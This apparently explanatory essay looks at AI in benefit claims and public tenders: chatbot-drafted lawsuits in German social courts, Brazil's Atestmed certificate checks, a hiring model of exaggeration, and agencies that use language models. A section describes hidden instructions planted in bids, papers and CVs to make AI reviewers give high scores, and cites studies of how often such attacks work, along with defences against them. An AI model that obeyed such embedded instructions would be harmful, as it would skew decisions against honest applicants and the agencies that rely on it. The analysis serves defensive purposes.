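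Many claimants who sue are right. According to claimant support groups cited in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026), about a third of the lawsuits against job centres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction, and officials' errors or omissions accounted for 51 percent of successful objections. The groups also report that urgent cases against job centres rose by 125 percent in the first seven months of 2026, which they link to harsher decisions. In Hesse, claimants won fully or partly in only 16 percent of rulings, but that figure leaves out the 78 percent of lawsuits that ended without a ruling, many of them in settlements or concessions by the agency.

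A falling success rate wouldn't prove that chatbots are doing harm. Suppose a court used to decide 900 cases a year and 300 claimants won. Chatbots lead to another 450 cases, of which 50 succeed. The success rate falls from 33 to 26 percent, but 50 more people get money they were owed. The other 400 cases fail and delay everyone else's.

Chatbots also mislead the people who rely on them. The judges' association says chatbots can help someone with poor German explain their circumstances. But they often fail to mention that a person must formally register as unemployed to receive unemployment benefit, or they suggest an urgent court application to someone who hasn't yet applied to the job centre. Lawyers would catch such mistakes, but few take these cases because the flat fees are low. According to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag (2026), there are about 1,600 specialist lawyers in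 social law, compared with about 11,300 in employment law.

In Rath's (2026) interview *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases could block the courts. The higher court in Hesse has suggested rethinking free access to the courts, since other German courts charge fees and give legal aid to people who can't afford them. Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee after lawsuits of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). The newspaper taz reported that the state justice ministers called in November 2026 for action against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee". Their resolutions are not binding, but the federal ministry often follows them, according to Schebitz's *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (2026).

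A fee would deter some of the 50 good cases in the example as well as some of the 400 hopeless ones, because people on basic income support have little cash whether or not their case is good. The judges' association prefers a digital filing service that guides people through the process. Such a service could ask whether the claimant has already applied to the job centre, which would stop one kind of hopeless case before it reached a judge.

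### Brazil's sickness benefit

The Brazilian case has more to do with gaming. Brazil's social security institute, INSS, pays a benefit to people who are temporarily too ill to work. Claimants normally had to see a federal medical examiner first. During the pandemic, when examinations ran late, INSS began accepting documents instead, according to the local news site Itabira Online. A 2022 law, quoted by the São Paulo bar association, OAB SP, lets the ministry waive the examiner's opinion.

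Under this procedure, called Atestmed, claimants apply through an app, a website or a phone line and send in a doctor's certificate. The Ministério da Previdência Social's guide, *Atestmed passo a passo*, lists what the certificate must contain: the patient's name, the date, the illness or its code, the expected period of rest, and the doctor's signature, stamp and registration number. Honest patients need this list, but forgers can use it too. Schmitz and colleagues include the benefit among their cases because some people have tried to get it with AI-generated medical certificates.

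INSS received more than 1.6 million of these requests in 2023 and refused 46 percent, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *INSS utiliza inteligência artificial para combater fraudes em atestados médicos* (2024). It refused requests when information was missing or raised doubts, and sent those claimants to an examiner. The refusal rate therefore does not measure fraud, since it would include genuine certificates that a doctor forgot to date.

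In January 2024 INSS began using AI to check the doctor's name, signature and registration number on medical certificates, and the address from which the file was sent. It also compares each certificate with millions of others in a database and with information such as the hospital where the doctor works, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *INSS vai permitir pedido de auxílio-doença em agência dos Correios*. This revealed different signatures under the same doctor's name. These checks don't depend on how well the certificate is written, so a better language model doesn't help a forger much. The checks would still miss certificates sold by a real doctor.

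Brazil also changed how long someone can receive the benefit without seeing an examiner:

| Rule | Longest period on documents alone |
|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | 180 days |
| Measure of June 2025 | 30 days, softened by a transition |
| Ordinance of October 2025 | 60 days, no extension |
| Planned from May 2026 | 30 days |

The June cut came in a measure that raised taxes on financial transactions, according to O Popular's *Fila da perícia do INSS pode crescer acima do previsto*; it wasn't a response to AI. FIEC (2025), a regional industry federation, describes the October limit, and Particle.news' *INSS Temporarily Doubles Atestmed Sick-Leave Limit to 60 Days Through April* describes the planned return to 30 days.

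Cutting the period a certificate can cover from 180 days to 30 reduces what one false certificate can earn by five-sixths, even if INSS doesn't recognise the forgery. But people who are ill for longer, such as someone who needs three months to recover from surgery, have to join the queue for an examination. Officials warned that the June cut would lengthen that queue to 3.6 million people by the end of 2025. An internal INSS evaluation had already recommended controls to ensure that claims involving a medical assessment meet the legal deadline of 45 days.

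The medical examiners' association, ANMP, wants to abolish Atestmed. It argues in *Necessária extinção do ATESTMED* (2025) that claims without an examination encourage opportunism and that the backlog has grown anyway. Its members carry out the examinations that Atestmed replaces, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about incentives is sound.

### When good writing stops being a signal

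Officials, like employers, have often taken a careful and specific letter as a sign of a serious applicant. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, built a mathematical model of hiring to study how useful such letters are when applicants have AI. In the model, an employer fills a fixed number of jobs. It can see each applicant's qualifications and work history, but must infer other qualities from a report the applicant writes. Exaggerating takes effort, and some applicants can do it more easily than others. The employer can't observe this skill at exaggerating, which has nothing to do with the job.

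In the model, an applicant with true quality *x* who reports a higher figure *r* loses c((r − x)/θ), where θ is the applicant's skill at exaggerating, and gains 1 from getting the job. If c(z) = z², exaggerating is worthwhile as long as r − x is no more than θ. An applicant therefore passes a required score of *r* if x + θ is at least *r*.

Suppose there are two groups with identical CVs. The strong applicants have a true quality of 60 and the weak ones 40:

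| Skill at exaggerating (θ) | Required score | Strong who pass | Weak who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for everyone | 65 | 100% | 0% |
| 50 for everyone | 105 | 100% | 0% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 105 | 55% | 35% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 | 550 | 51% | 49% |

If AI helps everybody equally, the employer can still separate the groups by raising the required score. The damage comes from differences in how well people can fake, as with the Kenyan payment rules. Qian and Yu proved that no hiring rule, however complicated, can avoid this damage. As the differences grow, the benefit of reading the reports shrinks to zero, and the best rule is close to ranking people by qualifications and work history alone. Qian and Yu call this "strategic feature collapse".

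As long as the spread is limited, the reports are still worth something. In the last row, a required score of 1,050 would admit 1 percent of the strong applicants and none of the weak, because a weak applicant would need a skill of 1,010, which nobody has. Qian and Yu's recommended rule uses this. The employer hires people with excellent records without asking for a report, and gives some of those it would otherwise reject a chance to qualify with a report that meets a very high standard. Under some additional assumptions, no other rule does noticeably better when the spread is large.

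Grants and tenders resemble this model because the money is limited. Benefits are different because the agency should pay everyone who qualifies, so a test that only 1 percent of entitled people can pass is useless. The first half of the rule still makes sense for benefits, since an agency can pay people whose records already establish their entitlement without asking for a written account. It needs to check the facts for everyone else, for example by interviewing them or calling the doctor who signed the certificate. Raising the standard of writing wouldn't work even if AI helped everyone equally, because a form that meets every criterion can't be improved.

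The model also assumes that skill at exaggerating is unrelated to quality among people with the same record. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, and cite a study in which writing-correction software increased hiring by making CVs clearer. An official who used to mark down badly written claims may have been penalising people for having less education, in which case losing that signal would be an improvement.

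### Agencies that let models read

Agencies also have reason to use language models, which can read a 300-page brief in seconds. Most of the AI tools Schmitz and colleagues recorded handle a single step, such as sorting public comments by opinion. Hesse's higher social court wants software to summarise long briefs, check whether cited rulings exist and examine claimants' income and assets. It says judges would still decide the cases.

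Other governments have given the models more to do. In 2024 Nevada hired Google to build a system that reads the record of an unemployment appeal and drafts the ruling, which a human referee reviews. The quality of that review matters more than the drafting, because a referee with five minutes per case will probably sign most drafts, including those with errors. Britain's DWP has used AI to read incoming letters so that staff can answer the people who seem most vulnerable first. This is safer because a misread letter delays a reply but does not take away anyone's benefit.

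In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister who would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. Until then Diella had mainly helped people obtain official documents. Software that scores bids may make it harder to bribe an evaluator, but an official can also favour a firm before there are any bids to score, by writing requirements that only that firm can meet or by splitting a contract to stay under a threshold.

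### Instructions hidden in submissions

A language model receives its instructions and the document it should assess as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in the document as if it were an instruction from the agency. A dishonest bidder could include an instruction to give a high score and make it hard for human readers to notice. In July 2025 the news organisation Nikkei found similar instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers from 14 institutions.

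Researchers have tested how well such instructions work, mostly on scientific papers and job applications. In 2025 the computer scientist Janis Keuper had various language models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Simple hidden instructions led some models to recommend accepting every paper, but many of the models were poor reviewers even without them, accepting more than 95 percent of papers. Also in 2025, Panagiotis Theocharopoulos and colleagues tested hidden instructions in about 500 papers. Instructions in English, Japanese and Chinese substantially changed scores and decisions, while the same instructions in Arabic had little effect.

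Honglin Mu and colleagues tried similar attacks on models that screen CVs, the closest setting to a benefit claim or a bid. Some kinds of attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, and the defences they tested also made the models reject more legitimate applicants. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may resist better. An agency would still need to test its own system this way before relying on it and after every update.

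An agency can also limit the damage by having the model only copy facts, such as the price or the date of an illness, into fixed fields, which ordinary software then checks against records. A hidden instruction could still falsify a field, but it couldn't get a claim approved just by telling the model to approve it. Unlike polished prose, a hidden instruction is good evidence of bad intent, though a preparer may have added it without the claimant's knowledge.

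### Rehearsing against the agency's model

Claimants can rent the same commercial models that agencies buy. A bidder can give the model the published criteria and a draft, ask for a score, rewrite the weakest passages and repeat. Trial and error used to require sending real claims to the agency. At $70 per stolen identity, 140 test claims would cost $9,800. If scoring a draft with a model costs one cent, 140 tries cost $1.40, and the agency never sees them. Strategic classification depends on gaming having a cost, and here that cost is close to zero.

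Rehearsal helps even if the bidder learns nothing about the rule. Suppose a bid needs 70 points out of 100, and changes in wording alone give the model's scores a standard deviation of 5 points. A mediocre bid that averages 62 has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If the bidder generates 50 versions and submits the one that scores best in rehearsal, the chance rises to about 94 percent, provided that the agency's copy scores each version the same way. A better bid that averages 68 has only a 34 percent chance if a firm submits it without rehearsing.

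In practice the bidder doesn't know the agency's exact instructions to the model, so the rehearsal is less accurate than this. Keeping those instructions secret helps, but probably not much, because tender criteria are public and wording that scores well under one set of instructions is likely to score well under another. Averaging the scores of several different models would help more, since a phrase that raises one model's score may not raise the others'.

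Honest claimants can also use a chatbot to test a claim before submitting it. If the chatbot finds a missing date on a medical certificate, the patient avoids a refusal and the agency avoids handling a second application. An agency could offer this check on its own website without revealing how it looks for fraud, as long as the tool checked only whether a claim is complete.

When an agency has to judge bids on their text, it could ask staff to grade a random sample without seeing the model's scores. If the bids that the model rates highest no longer get better grades from staff than the others, bidders have probably learned to write for the model.
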